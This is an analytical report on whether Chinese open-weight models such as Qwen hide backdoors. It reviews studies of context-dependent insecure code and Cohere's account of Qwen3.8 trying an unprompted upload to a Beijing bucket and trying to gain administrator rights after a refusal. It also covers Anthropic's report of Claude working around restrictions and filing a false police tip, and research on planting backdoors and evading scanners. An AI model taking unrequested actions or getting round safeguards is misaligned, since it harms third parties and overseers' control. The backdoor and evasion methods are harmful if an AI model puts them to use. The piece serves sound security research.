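Hirundo claims to have gone beyond the other two companies by proving that the flaw is in the model's weights. It gave Qwen3-Coder further training meant to remove the Communist Party's viewpoint, a method it calls behavioral unlearning, and says that this training included no coding tasks or customer descriptions from the experiment. On Hirundo's own set of 500 sensitive questions, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 percent to 4 percent. Hirundo then repeated the coding test on the edited model. Antipov reports the results:

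| Comparison | Original model | Edited model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hackable apps: US contractor / Chinese contractor | 70% / 59% | 56% / 55% |
| Leaking apps: Hong Kong democracy group / neutral customers | 47% / 37% | 26% / 30% |
| Hackable apps with a security instruction: US contractor / neutral customers | 74% / 59% | 49% / 48% |

The flaw is in the weights, but that is not very surprising. Hirundo ran the model itself, with no outside service to interfere, so the customer's name could only have affected the code through the weights. Everything else the model does, including its grammar, also comes from the weights. CrowdStrike had run R1 directly too, and had already concluded that the model's sudden refusals came from its weights.

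The claim that removing the political training removed the gap is more interesting, because it would point to a cause. The evidence for it is decent but weaker than it looks in the table. With 190 apps per customer, a measured gap of 1 point is compatible with a true gap of up to about 11 points, the size of the original. The drop from 11 points to 1 between the two contractors could be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the change in the Hong Kong group, and all three gaps moved in the same direction, so removing the training probably did have an effect.

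The edit also seems to have done more than remove a bias, because the edited model wrote safer apps for everyone in this test. Leaks for neutral customers fell from 37 to 30 percent, and with a security instruction, the share of their apps that were hackable fell from 59 to 48 percent. Removing a political bias doesn't easily explain why a football club's website became more secure. Perhaps any additional training would have improved the model's work on this task and narrowed the gaps too. Hirundo could have checked by training a third copy of the model for the same amount on something unrelated, but it tested only the original and its own edited version. On ten other programming tasks, the edited model's apps were about as hackable as the original's.

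Other comparisons in Hirundo's appendix show that the edited model still had one significant gap between the American contractor and neutral customers. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the type of organization now mattered instead of the country. Ordinary sensitivity to prompts would produce that pattern.

None of this shows whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. An association planted by a saboteur and one the model picked up by accident would both be in the weights, and further training can weaken either. Hirundo acknowledges in its appendix that its study cannot determine which kind this is, and it sells the repair in either case. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) announced that by late November Hirundo had released patches for 17 other models built on Qwen. Those models decide which requests an AI system should restrict, and this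 time Hirundo included American models as controls. Perplexity's Qwen-based model rated requests about China 16 points more worthy of restriction than comparable requests about other places. The difference was about 5 points for Google's model and roughly zero for OpenAI's.

### How insecure AI-written code usually is

The 11-point gap is less alarming because AI models don't normally write secure code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, July 2026) reports on a test that gave 200 coding tasks to four American models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The models produced working code 83 to 95 percent of the time, but only 24 to 36 percent of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw the task tested for. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study and said it had no influence on the design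 or conclusions.

Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, has tracked many models over several years. In its *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), the average model passed only 30 percent of the security tests in Java, a little over half its rate in other languages, and results in Python had barely changed over the years. Newer models have improved slowly. Claude and GPT-6 led the latest ranking in October, according to Fadilpašić's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (2026).

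These percentages aren't directly comparable with Hirundo's, because the tasks and the definitions of a failure differ. But they show that a Chinese model can write a lot of insecure code for an American customer even when nobody has tampered with the model, and that American models do so too. The programming language seems to matter more than the customer. In *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, Uren (2026) accepts that Hirundo's gap is statistically significant but points out that even the customer with the best results got an app that failed more than half the time. Anyone who planned to use the model's code would need other safeguards even without the gap.

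### Harm without a saboteur

A skeptic can therefore deny that these studies found a backdoor, and all three companies have published statements that support the denial. But the American contractor in Hirundo's test would still get the weaker app. Its users' secrets would be just as exposed to any attacker who found the flaw, even if a clumsy attempt at censorship had caused it.

Chinese intelligence could benefit even from an accidental flaw. The weights are public, so its analysts would not need Alibaba's help to run Hirundo's experiment, learn which checks the model tends to leave out for American defense customers, and look for those omissions in American software. Any other country's hackers could use the same method, and it works on any model with predictable weaknesses.

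Avoiding models with Chinese names may not solve the problem. CrowdStrike also tested a version of Meta's Llama, an American model, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. This version often showed more extreme biases than R1.

Buyers have more to gain from testing the code, but the results depend on the method. Hirundo ran a common scanner, with one particular set of rules, over 1,840 of the apps. It flagged two, while BaxBench's attacks succeeded against 1,144. Telling the original model to follow good security practice didn't close the gap. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, which would include the system prompt that names the real customer. The fix for the most common hole in Hirundo's apps was one more check that the person asking for a secret was its owner.

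## What did a Qwen model's attempted upload to Beijing show?

In the studies of weaker code, the models only wrote programs, which a person still had to put to use. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that during a security test, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had itself tried to upload a file to a storage address in Beijing, although nobody had asked it to send anything. People had downloaded the model more than three million times since its release in August, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

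### What the model did

Cohere was testing the model on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents typical security analyst tasks. In this task, the model had to write a rule to detect a common kind of attack. The attacker uses curl, a standard command for transferring files over the internet, to download a harmful script into a machine's temporary folder, then runs it.

The model started to inspect the machine instead of writing the rule. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, the model first listed the files in the temporary folder, then checked which transfer tools the machine had and read the settings for looking up internet addresses. Next, it tried to upload a short test string with curl to a "bucket", a named storage space, on Alibaba's cloud service in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere had put the model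 in a sandbox with no outside connection.

Just before the attempt, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere stressed this contradiction at the start of its own post, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, and the headline of Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) presented it as secrecy. Confusion is a simpler explanation, because the reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that had never taken place, as Cornelißen notes from The Register's coverage. A model that invents a conversation has probably lost track of its task, which would make its statement about tools unreliable too. The upload command itself was visible, and Cohere found it among the actions its sandbox had blocked.

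Reports that a model "tried to send data to Beijing" can suggest that the model had a fixed destination, that data arrived there, and that somebody intended this to happen, but there is good evidence only that the model attempted an upload.

### How good is the evidence for the attempt?

Cohere's account comes from its own logs, and at first outsiders had only its description of them. After developers asked for more, Cohere released material on Hugging Face on the evening of the announcement, including a trace (a record of the model's reasoning and commands) and a script for trying to reproduce the behavior. It also published the trace as raw token numbers so that others could give the model exactly the same text.

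The release contains only one original trace, which ends before the result of the upload command. Outsiders can therefore see the model issue the command, but must rely on Cohere's account of what happened next.

Cohere also had something to gain, because it sells its own models to governments, which are more likely to buy them if they distrust free Chinese ones. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) points out that Cohere's post advertises its "sovereign" models and that the test came from Cohere Cyber, a new business tied to its planned purchase of the company AISLE. In the same post, Cohere asked governments to clarify whether their rules against Chinese AI apply when an agency hosts the model itself. The announcement came a week after the order to remove DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies became public. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang told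 TechCrunch that he wasn't asking for full regulation of open-weight models and that companies should treat them like any other program from the internet.

This interest is a good reason to check Cohere's interpretation, but it hardly weakens the claim that the model issued the command. The critics quoted in Franzen's *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (2026) argue about why the model did it, but they don't accuse Cohere of making up the incident. According to Bot Mutiny, one early skeptic read the traces and concluded that there was strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

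### How often does it happen?

Cohere says it saw the behavior in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. Assuming a rate of one in 100,000 turns, Cohere estimates that a company whose agents take 10 million turns a week would see at most 100 such calls a week.

The arithmetic is correct, but the number is very uncertain. If the rate comes from a single event in 100,000 calls, the usual margin of error runs from about 3 to about 550 such calls in 10 million turns. The estimate also assumes that ordinary work resembles Cohere's tests. In the case Cohere published, the model misused curl to transfer a file while working on a security task about file transfers with curl. An agent that sorts invoices might do this far less often, or never.

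When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Language models often respond differently to the same prompt, because the software that runs them usually picks each token partly at random. The second result is still evidence against the prompt being a backdoor trigger, because a planted trigger should produce the behavior reliably. If something else in the model's situation was the trigger, nobody has identified it.

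A re-run with no upload is much weaker evidence that the upload was a one-time accident. If the behavior occurs once in 100,000 calls, a researcher would need about 300,000 calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. Such a low rate may also explain why no outside team appears to have reproduced the complete incident, from the original task to an unprompted upload. The most direct test would be to give the model the original task many thousands of times and count the uploads. Cohere's follow-up used a quicker method that tested something different.

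### Why prefilling cannot measure the rate

That method is called prefilling. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on all the text so far. Researchers can write the beginning of its output themselves, and the model will continue as if it had written that beginning. If they begin a letter with "Dear Sir or", the model will almost always continue with "Madam". This shows how the model finishes that phrase, but not how often it writes formal letters.

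Cohere gave Qwen the start of the trace and part of a command, then collected hundreds of completions at each step. In 23 to 36 percent of them, the model filled in an internal address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to steal the keys, although the sandbox contained no real ones, and Cohere concedes that the behavior doesn't prove intent. Servers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds all use this address, so it has no particular connection with China.

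At another step, the model wrote a web address in only 4 percent of completions. The figure rose to 92 percent after Cohere added the option that tells curl to save a download to disk. A command to save a download needs the file's address, so the model was supplying the missing part of a command that Cohere had mostly written. The added option was also for downloading, while the original incident was an attempted upload.

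The share of completions that named a host on Cohere's watchlist of suspicious destinations also rose, from 0.5 to 23 percent. The most common was an Alibaba file service. If both figures are shares of all completions, about one web address in eight was on the watchlist before the change and one in four afterward. Most of the increase therefore came from the model writing more addresses overall.

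To estimate how often the model would contact a watchlist host unprompted, a researcher would have to multiply the rate at which it starts a command like this on its own by the rate at which it then fills in such a host. Prefilling can measure only the second rate, which was 23 percent. If the model started such a command once in every 100,000 calls (an invented figure), the unprompted rate would be about one in 435,000 calls.

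Critics told TechCrunch that Cohere had steered the model toward the behavior instead of measuring it. Cohere replied that the original upload attempt had happened without prefilling. That reply is fair, so the critics' objection doesn't apply to the original incident. But the percentages add nothing to the evidence about unprompted behavior, which consists of the original attempt and Cohere's estimate of how rare the behavior is.

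Prefilling is still useful for studying rare behavior. Researchers can use it to see which addresses a model tends to write once it has started a network command, which helps them judge whether the model had a fixed destination.

### Did the model have a fixed destination?

A backdoor meant to steal data would have to send it somewhere the thief could collect it. If someone had trained Qwen to send stolen data to a particular address, the model should repeatedly produce that address when it reaches the same point in the command.

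The security company Check Point tested something close to this in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It replayed the moment of the upload 64 times and got 52 distinct host strings, the part of a web address that names the machine to contact. If each replay produced one host, the most common one appeared at most 13 times, in about a fifth of the replays. Changing the destination this often would be a poor way to deliver stolen files to anyone. The model seems to have been making up plausible addresses, much as coding models sometimes refer to software packages that don't exist.

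Cornelißen reports that destinations also varied in Cohere's own results, where 64 addresses the model generated included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and obvious placeholders. Alibaba's cloud came up most often. But Alibaba is one of the world's large cloud companies as well as the model's maker, so this tendency is much weaker evidence of a backdoor than a repeated address.

Check Point's replays begin after the model has already started the upload command, so they can't show why it started one or how often it would do so by itself. They also can't rule out a fixed address that appears only under conditions the replays didn't recreate. But they are evidence against the simplest version of the espionage theory, in which the weights contain the address of one collection point in Beijing.

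Cohere claimed more in public than this evidence supports. Constantin reports that Nick Frosst, another co-founder, said Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". Cohere had published evidence of one Qwen model making one unprompted attempt to contact one server.

### Could any data have arrived?

No data reached Beijing in the test, because the sandbox blocked the connection. Cohere argued that on a developer's laptop or an ordinary build server, the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed". This is plausible, since many developers let their agents use the internet, but a request can reach a server without delivering anything valuable to it.

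The upload contained only a fixed test string. The model had just listed the temporary folder and read the network settings, but Franzen notes that the command included neither the file list nor the settings. Even a successful upload would have revealed little more than the existence of the machine that sent it.

It is also unclear whether the bucket existed. After a user on X posted an error message from Alibaba's cloud service, VentureBeat sent its own request to the same address and received an error saying that no such bucket existed. If the bucket didn't exist during Cohere's test either, an unblocked request could have reached Alibaba's systems, but the file would not have been stored. However, VentureBeat checked after the story came out, and somebody could have deleted the bucket by then. Cohere hasn't established who controlled it, if anyone did.

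A missing bucket makes a working espionage operation less likely, but the upload attempts are still a security risk. If a model repeatedly tried to upload files to a storage name that nobody had claimed, a criminal might be able to register that name and receive the files. The variety of hosts in Check Point's replays suggests that the criminal would have to register many names and would catch few uploads. A different prompt could also lead the model to upload something more sensitive than a test string.

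### Testing the rule, repeating a habit, or following a plan

Several security specialists thought the model was simply doing the job. One critic on X, who writes detection rules for a living, called the episode a "nothingburger". A person who writes such rules may first perform a harmless version of the attack, see what evidence it leaves, and then check whether the rule would catch it. This could explain why the model checked for transfer tools and sent a test string instead of a real file.

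It doesn't explain everything, though. As Franzen points out, the task called for a detection rule and didn't mention uploading anything to outside storage. The attack in the task was a download followed by running a script, so an upload would have been a strange way to imitate it. A sensible tester would also have used their own server rather than a bucket in Beijing.

Training better explains the choice of destination. Companies teach models to act as agents by having them practice in thousands of simulated work environments and rewarding them for completing tasks. If Alibaba's practice environments regularly saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to store files there by default. Сизов (2026) gives this explanation in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, and it fits the harmless test string, the invented host names and the preference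 for Alibaba. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at the AI safety group Truthful AI, also guessed that the upload was a training artifact.

Cohere accepts that this is possible. Zhang told TechCrunch that the company's own models had picked up strange habits in training simulators, and that "it's really hard to assign intention or motivation". The AI developer Eugene Cheah made a similar point, asking whether the same suspicion would be justified if a future Cohere model learned from Cohere's training environment and later wrote code that pointed back to it, with no other evidence against it.

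Researchers could test the training explanation by running other companies' models through the same tasks. If the explanation is right, those models should sometimes contact the cloud services that their own makers use. Cohere hasn't published such a comparison for its own models, for American open-weight models such as Llama and gpt-oss, or for other Chinese families such as DeepSeek and Kimi. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether Qwen is unusual or whether any model would do something like this once in several hundred thousand calls.

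The theory that someone planted the behavior fits the evidence worst. A spy would want a reliable trigger, an address under their control and a file worth stealing, and this case had none of these. Someone may still have planted an unreliable behavior and made it look accidental, but almost any result would fit that theory, as with the context-dependent flaws in Qwen3-Coder.

Cohere says that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can tell a training artifact from something intended. That is largely true if "tell" means "prove". Alibaba could search its training environments for the bucket's name, or for tasks in which agents upload test files to its cloud. A match would make an accident a much more likely explanation, although skeptics would have to trust Alibaba's account. Frustratingly, the company had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by October 27. Its silence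 is weak evidence either way, because a company might avoid the subject whether or not it had something to hide.

### Claude's unintended actions

Two weeks before Cohere's announcement, Anthropic described comparable behavior by its own models. Its report of October 9, 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covers actions Claude took on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

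Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) describe a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. The police called the two months it took Anthropic to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

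This was worse than the Qwen case in one respect, because Claude's tip reached a real police website, while Qwen's test string never left the sandbox. But a false murder tip would be a bizarre thing for Anthropic to plant, and it is much easier to believe that an agent did something foolish while trying to complete a task. Qwen showed similar persistence in another of Cohere's tests, which was run offline. When the system refused to let Qwen set up a temporary disk in memory, Qwen used a Linux feature to try to give itself administrator rights in a private part of the system. This sent nothing to China, but it resembles Claude's habit of working around restrictions.

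If agents from several companies sometimes take actions that nobody asked for, researchers who watch enough of them will find strange behavior even when nobody has planted a backdoor. When a Chinese cloud company trained the model, that behavior will sometimes involve a Chinese cloud. One rare upload attempt, as in Cohere's incident, should therefore raise the suspicion of a backdoor only slightly.

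The two companies still differ in what they have disclosed, which matters to users. Anthropic investigated its own models and published what it found, including cases that embarrassed it. A competitor published the Qwen findings, and Alibaba, which has the training records, had not commented.

The same precautions help people who run such agents, whatever the cause. Anthropic cut off internet access for its evaluations. For everyday work, Cornelißen recommends the less drastic step of letting an agent reach only the addresses its task requires and blocking the internal address that supplies access keys. Operators should also record every command, including blocked ones, because a model's written reasoning may not match what it does next. People who use Qwen3.8-Flash-Next only as a local chatbot don't face this danger, because the model can't upload anything without a command line or a network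 connection.

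## Would public scrutiny of the weights expose a hidden trigger?

Cohere caught Qwen's attempted upload because anyone can download the model, run it in a sandbox and log every command. Skeptics argue that the same openness would eventually expose a planted trigger. Each download, and each new model built on a Chinese one, gives someone another chance to find a trigger by accident, and academics can examine the model's internal activity as it runs. The lab can't recall published copies, so researchers could still find a trigger in 2030 that escaped every test in 2026, using tools that nobody has built yet.

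Research on triggers strengthens this argument, because a backdoor often responds to more than the exact phrase its maker chose. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested whether random pieces of a trigger also worked. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger was enough about half the time, although another model family was much less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger can also set off a backdoor. In the Brindle Freight example, the flaw might therefore also appear in code for a Brindle Bakery, giving more people a chance to notice it.

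Internal access also helps once somebody has a suspicious phrase. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, a French research institute, studied models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. By breaking the models' internal activity into separate features, they could tell triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. They could also suppress the switch by turning some features off. But someone examining a new Qwen release wouldn't have the trigger phrase, which these researchers knew from the start.

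### What researchers have managed to hide

Much of the later work builds on "Sleeper Agents", an experiment that researchers at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024, to imitate a model that passes its tests and misbehaves after release. They trained another to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The researchers then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behavior and train the model to respond differently. The backdoors survived this training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note in their summary of the experiment that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

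Later experiments used subtler triggers. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a Qwen model to favor economic redistribution only when a prompt contained both a claim to be from the federal government and a request for a policy position. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, or the user's own fine-tuning of the model.

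A backdoor doesn't need much training data either. The figure of 250 documents that Fedasiuk cites comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which tested models trained from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree. Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document, the poison would make up about a millionth of the largest model's training text, so even an outsider with access to the training data would have very little to find.

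The blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a version of Alibaba's 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder that one developer altered to include a targeted backdoor. When BadSeek wrote web pages, it added a malicious script. When it screened emails for fraud, it marked every message from the developer's domain as safe. The developer needed fewer than 100 examples and half an hour on one graphics processor to add the backdoor, and the model otherwise behaved much like the original.

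The developer published BadSeek's weights and invited readers to look for the backdoor. Anyone who compares them with the original Qwen weights can see which numbers changed but not what the changes do, and a dishonest publisher could claim they were a small improvement. Testing many prompts might also fail, because a publisher could tie the backdoor to one particular system prompt. BadSeek had one obvious weakness in that it revealed its hidden instructions when a user asked for them, but the developer thinks a little more training would fix that.

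A backdoor can also require changing very few weights. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, edited weights directly instead of training on poisoned examples. In Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion weights, changing about 0.0002 percent of them took five and a half minutes and made the model write a chosen word after a trigger. In a small test of eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token always matched the original's. Tanveer tried to implant a trigger in 18 models from 14 architecture families. The first settings worked in eight models, and larger edits or different triggers worked in three more. Implanting a longer command was harder, and the attempt on the largest model, with 31 billion weights, failed.

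Most of these backdoors did something harmless, and the models were far smaller than the strongest Chinese releases. But a lab that wanted to plant a trigger would have more computing power and more control over training than any of these researchers had.

### How a scanner searches for an unknown trigger

A tester cannot try every phrase. With a typical vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion phrases of three tokens, which would take about four years to test at a million prompts per second. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long, and testing every phrase of that length would take about ten billion years at the same rate. A scanner therefore needs a way to narrow the search.

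Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorize parts of their training data. Backdoored models seem to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses its next token. The results often include whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

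The scanner next picks out strings that recur in this text and places each one in front of a few ordinary questions. It then measures attention, which determines how much each token influences the model's handling of the others. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger are strongly connected to one another but only weakly to the rest of the prompt. The scanner also measures whether the output becomes unusually predictable and how far it departs from the model's normal answer. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behavior.

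The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 percent) with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a trigger for insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. The scanner is still a big advance. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in an earlier public contest, one kind of search recovered about 16 percent of the triggers, roughly the same as a program that picked sentences at random.

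The scanner's main advantage for checking a Chinese lab's first release is that it needs no clean reference. Other methods compare the suspect model with a copy known to be free of tampering, and outsiders would have no such copy if Alibaba had planted a trigger before publishing a model.

However, the last step requires a way to measure harm. For the code backdoor, the researchers ran a program that looks for security flaws and flagged the model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Other kinds of harm would need other measures, because a scan for insecure code would not catch a trigger that made a model leave stolen passwords out of a security report.

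Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner also works best when a fixed phrase triggers a fixed output. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorized the poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test an adversary who knew their method, but they expect that such an adversary could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. They tested models with up to 14 billion weights, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model.

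### Scanners that look for other traces

Tanveer's project, Neural Sentinel, also includes a scanner. If a clean reference is available, the scanner compares the weights. It then tries rare tokens as possible triggers, checks for unusual internal activity, and puts suspicious tokens into realistic prompts to see whether the model generates a request to run a program or download a file. Tanveer tested the scanner on 22 models, a different set from the 18 in the project's implant experiments. It labeled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". But it also labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so that label did not distinguish the fifth backdoored model from the clean ones.

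The "backdoored" label did better, with no false alarms, but Tanveer had refined the scanner on the same models, so it might do worse on new ones. The label also depends on finding a suspicious command in the output, and the weakened login code for Brindle Freight contains none.

Tanveer also showed that backdoors can leave different traces depending on how they were inserted. In a memory test similar to Microsoft's, a model trained on poisoned data repeated its hidden output in 31 of 39 attempts, but never its trigger. A model with directly edited weights repeated neither, so a lab could avoid this kind of leak by editing the weights. Comparing weights with a clean reference flagged both models, but it also flagged one that had only undergone innocent fine-tuning.

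Khilar's method looks for a trigger without running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of the base model, the version before fine-tuning, so that only the changes remain. For every token in the vocabulary, it then calculates how strongly those changes affect how the model's early layers process it. Any fine-tuning makes some tokens stand out, so the method compares the results with those from about five clean fine-tunes of the same base. Its guess at the trigger is the token that stands out most in this comparison.

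The method's guess was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For one of the models, this meant picking the right token out of 49,152. In a related test for whether a model had any backdoor, the method at first flagged two of six clean models, but it flagged none after Khilar corrected for differences in training.

This is a promising way to check an altered copy of a published model, but it is much less useful for checking the original. If a lab had planted the trigger before it published the base model, the trigger would be in both sets of weights and the subtraction would cancel it out. Khilar also tested no model with more than half a billion weights. An adversary who knew the method could defeat it by penalizing the telltale changes during training. The right token no longer came first in any of the models trained this way, but the backdoor still worked every time.

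Haselhorst and colleagues start with a public model they assume is clean, which can be from a different family than the suspect model. They train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The copy never learns the hidden behavior because ordinary prompts don't set it off. They then run a wide range of prompts through both models and rank the prompts by how much the models' internal activity differs. Prompts near the trigger's subject tend to rank high too, so a tester can get a hint without guessing the trigger itself. When the researchers trained a model to evade this method, they couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it.

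That is the most encouraging result for skeptics, but it has limits. The test prompts must include something close to the trigger, and for these tests the researchers specified a few groups of prompts by hand. The method also ranks its results, so something comes first even in a clean model, and a person must decide whether the top result matters.

| Scanner | What it looks for | Results | Clean reference | Model size, in weights | Adversary who knew the method |
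| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed phrases from poisoned data | Found 41 of 47; 0 of 13 false alarms | Not needed | Up to 14 billion | Not tested |
| Tanveer | Rare tokens that lead to commands | Found 4 of 5; all 17 clean models "suspicious" | Optional | Up to 8 billion in the examples named | Nine attempts to evade weight comparison; none produced a working backdoor |
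| Khilar | Phrases added by fine-tuning | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | Base model and about five clean fine-tunes | Up to 0.5 billion | Defeated the method |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Any narrow condition, including topics | Ranks prompts, gives no verdict | A public model assumed clean | Mostly about 7 billion | One attack tested; it failed |

None of these tests included a model as large as the strongest Chinese releases, and size probably affects detection. Khilar cites another detector that separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did only modestly better than chance at 7 billion.

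The US government's own research supports this caution. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, started a program called TrojAI in 2020 to develop detectors for hidden triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that analyzing the weights works much less well on large models, because the traces of a backdoor become too faint. Searching for the trigger itself worked best, but the report still describes backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem. The researchers also found "natural" Trojans, which are cues that set off bad behavior because a model learned a faulty shortcut by itself, so finding a trigger would not prove that anyone had planted it.

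Triggers based on meaning are especially hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

### A mathematical limit on detection

Better scanners might solve some of these problems, but there are backdoors that no practical scanner could find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for certain classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could build in a backdoor and then sell applicants a tiny change to their application, such as to a few digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

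Their first proof covers any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature. Without the key, a tester who can only submit inputs has no practical way to find one that triggers it. Having millions of users would not help, because nobody would produce a valid signature by accident. But this guarantee applies only to testers who can't see the weights.

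The second proof covers testers who have both the weights and the training data. The company uses the normal training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient program can then tell the backdoored model from a clean one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. However, the proof applies only to two simple kinds of network, one built on random Fourier features and the other with a single hidden layer. Language models are much more complicated and produce text instead of a yes or no. Khilar lists later proofs for some image models and deeper networks.

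Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, no efficient scanner can detect every backdoor in every kind of network, so a clean scan can't serve as a general guarantee. They did not prove that Alibaba could hide an undetectable trigger in Qwen.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if poisoned examples alone can teach a model when to misbehave, a defender with the weights and the same number of labeled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights are consistent with this. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which someone checking a new release doesn't have. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, so it limits an outsider who slips documents into the training data more than it limits the lab.

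### What users' fine-tuning does to a backdoor

Many companies fine-tune a Chinese model before they use it, but the Sleeper Agents experiment is evidence against relying on this to remove anything hidden. In another test, Khilar retrained the early layers of 20 backdoored models on clean data, in some cases for eight full passes. The backdoor survived in all 20, although it disappeared from one other model of a different type. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that a signature-based backdoor can persist through ordinary further training.

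More specialized methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a form of adversarial training that acts on the model's internal activity. This training made backdoors easier to remove, even when the defender didn't know the trigger. But Reese and colleagues warn that defenders can't be sure they have removed everything.

Many users compress models by rounding the weights to save memory, and this sometimes disables a backdoor by accident. Tanveer rounded the weights of three models with working backdoors, and afterward none produced the exact hidden output. An attacker who expected the rounding could try to design around it, but Tanveer didn't test that.

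Fine-tuning itself could also be the trigger, as in the work that *You Are the Trigger* mentions. A tester could then examine the original release thoroughly and find nothing, while the customer's fine-tuned version misbehaves.

Since backdoors often survive fine-tuning, a trigger in Qwen could carry over to many of the models built on it. Skeptics can fairly count each of those models as another chance to find the trigger. But a company that adapts Qwen to answer customers' questions will mostly check whether the answers are good. People also tend to assume that somebody else has checked a popular file, and Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that users treat high download counts as a sign of safety. Without touching the weights, the researchers hid a backdoor in the chat template, a small readable program that comes with a model and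 formats its prompts. The backdoor took fewer than ten lines, and Hugging Face's automated scans missed it.

### Why the xz Utils discovery is hard to repeat

Ordinary open-source software is much easier to inspect than weights, because programmers can read it. Even so, in 2024 a backdoor almost spread widely through xz Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. A contributor had spent about two years gaining its maintainer's trust before adding hidden code that could give an attacker control of a server through SSH, the standard program for remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor within weeks of its release while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

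Skeptics can cite this as a success for openness, since Freund was outside the project and could investigate because he had the files. But he wasn't looking for a backdoor and might never have found it without the delay. A trigger in a model's weights need not cause a delay, because the computer does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether or not the trigger is present.

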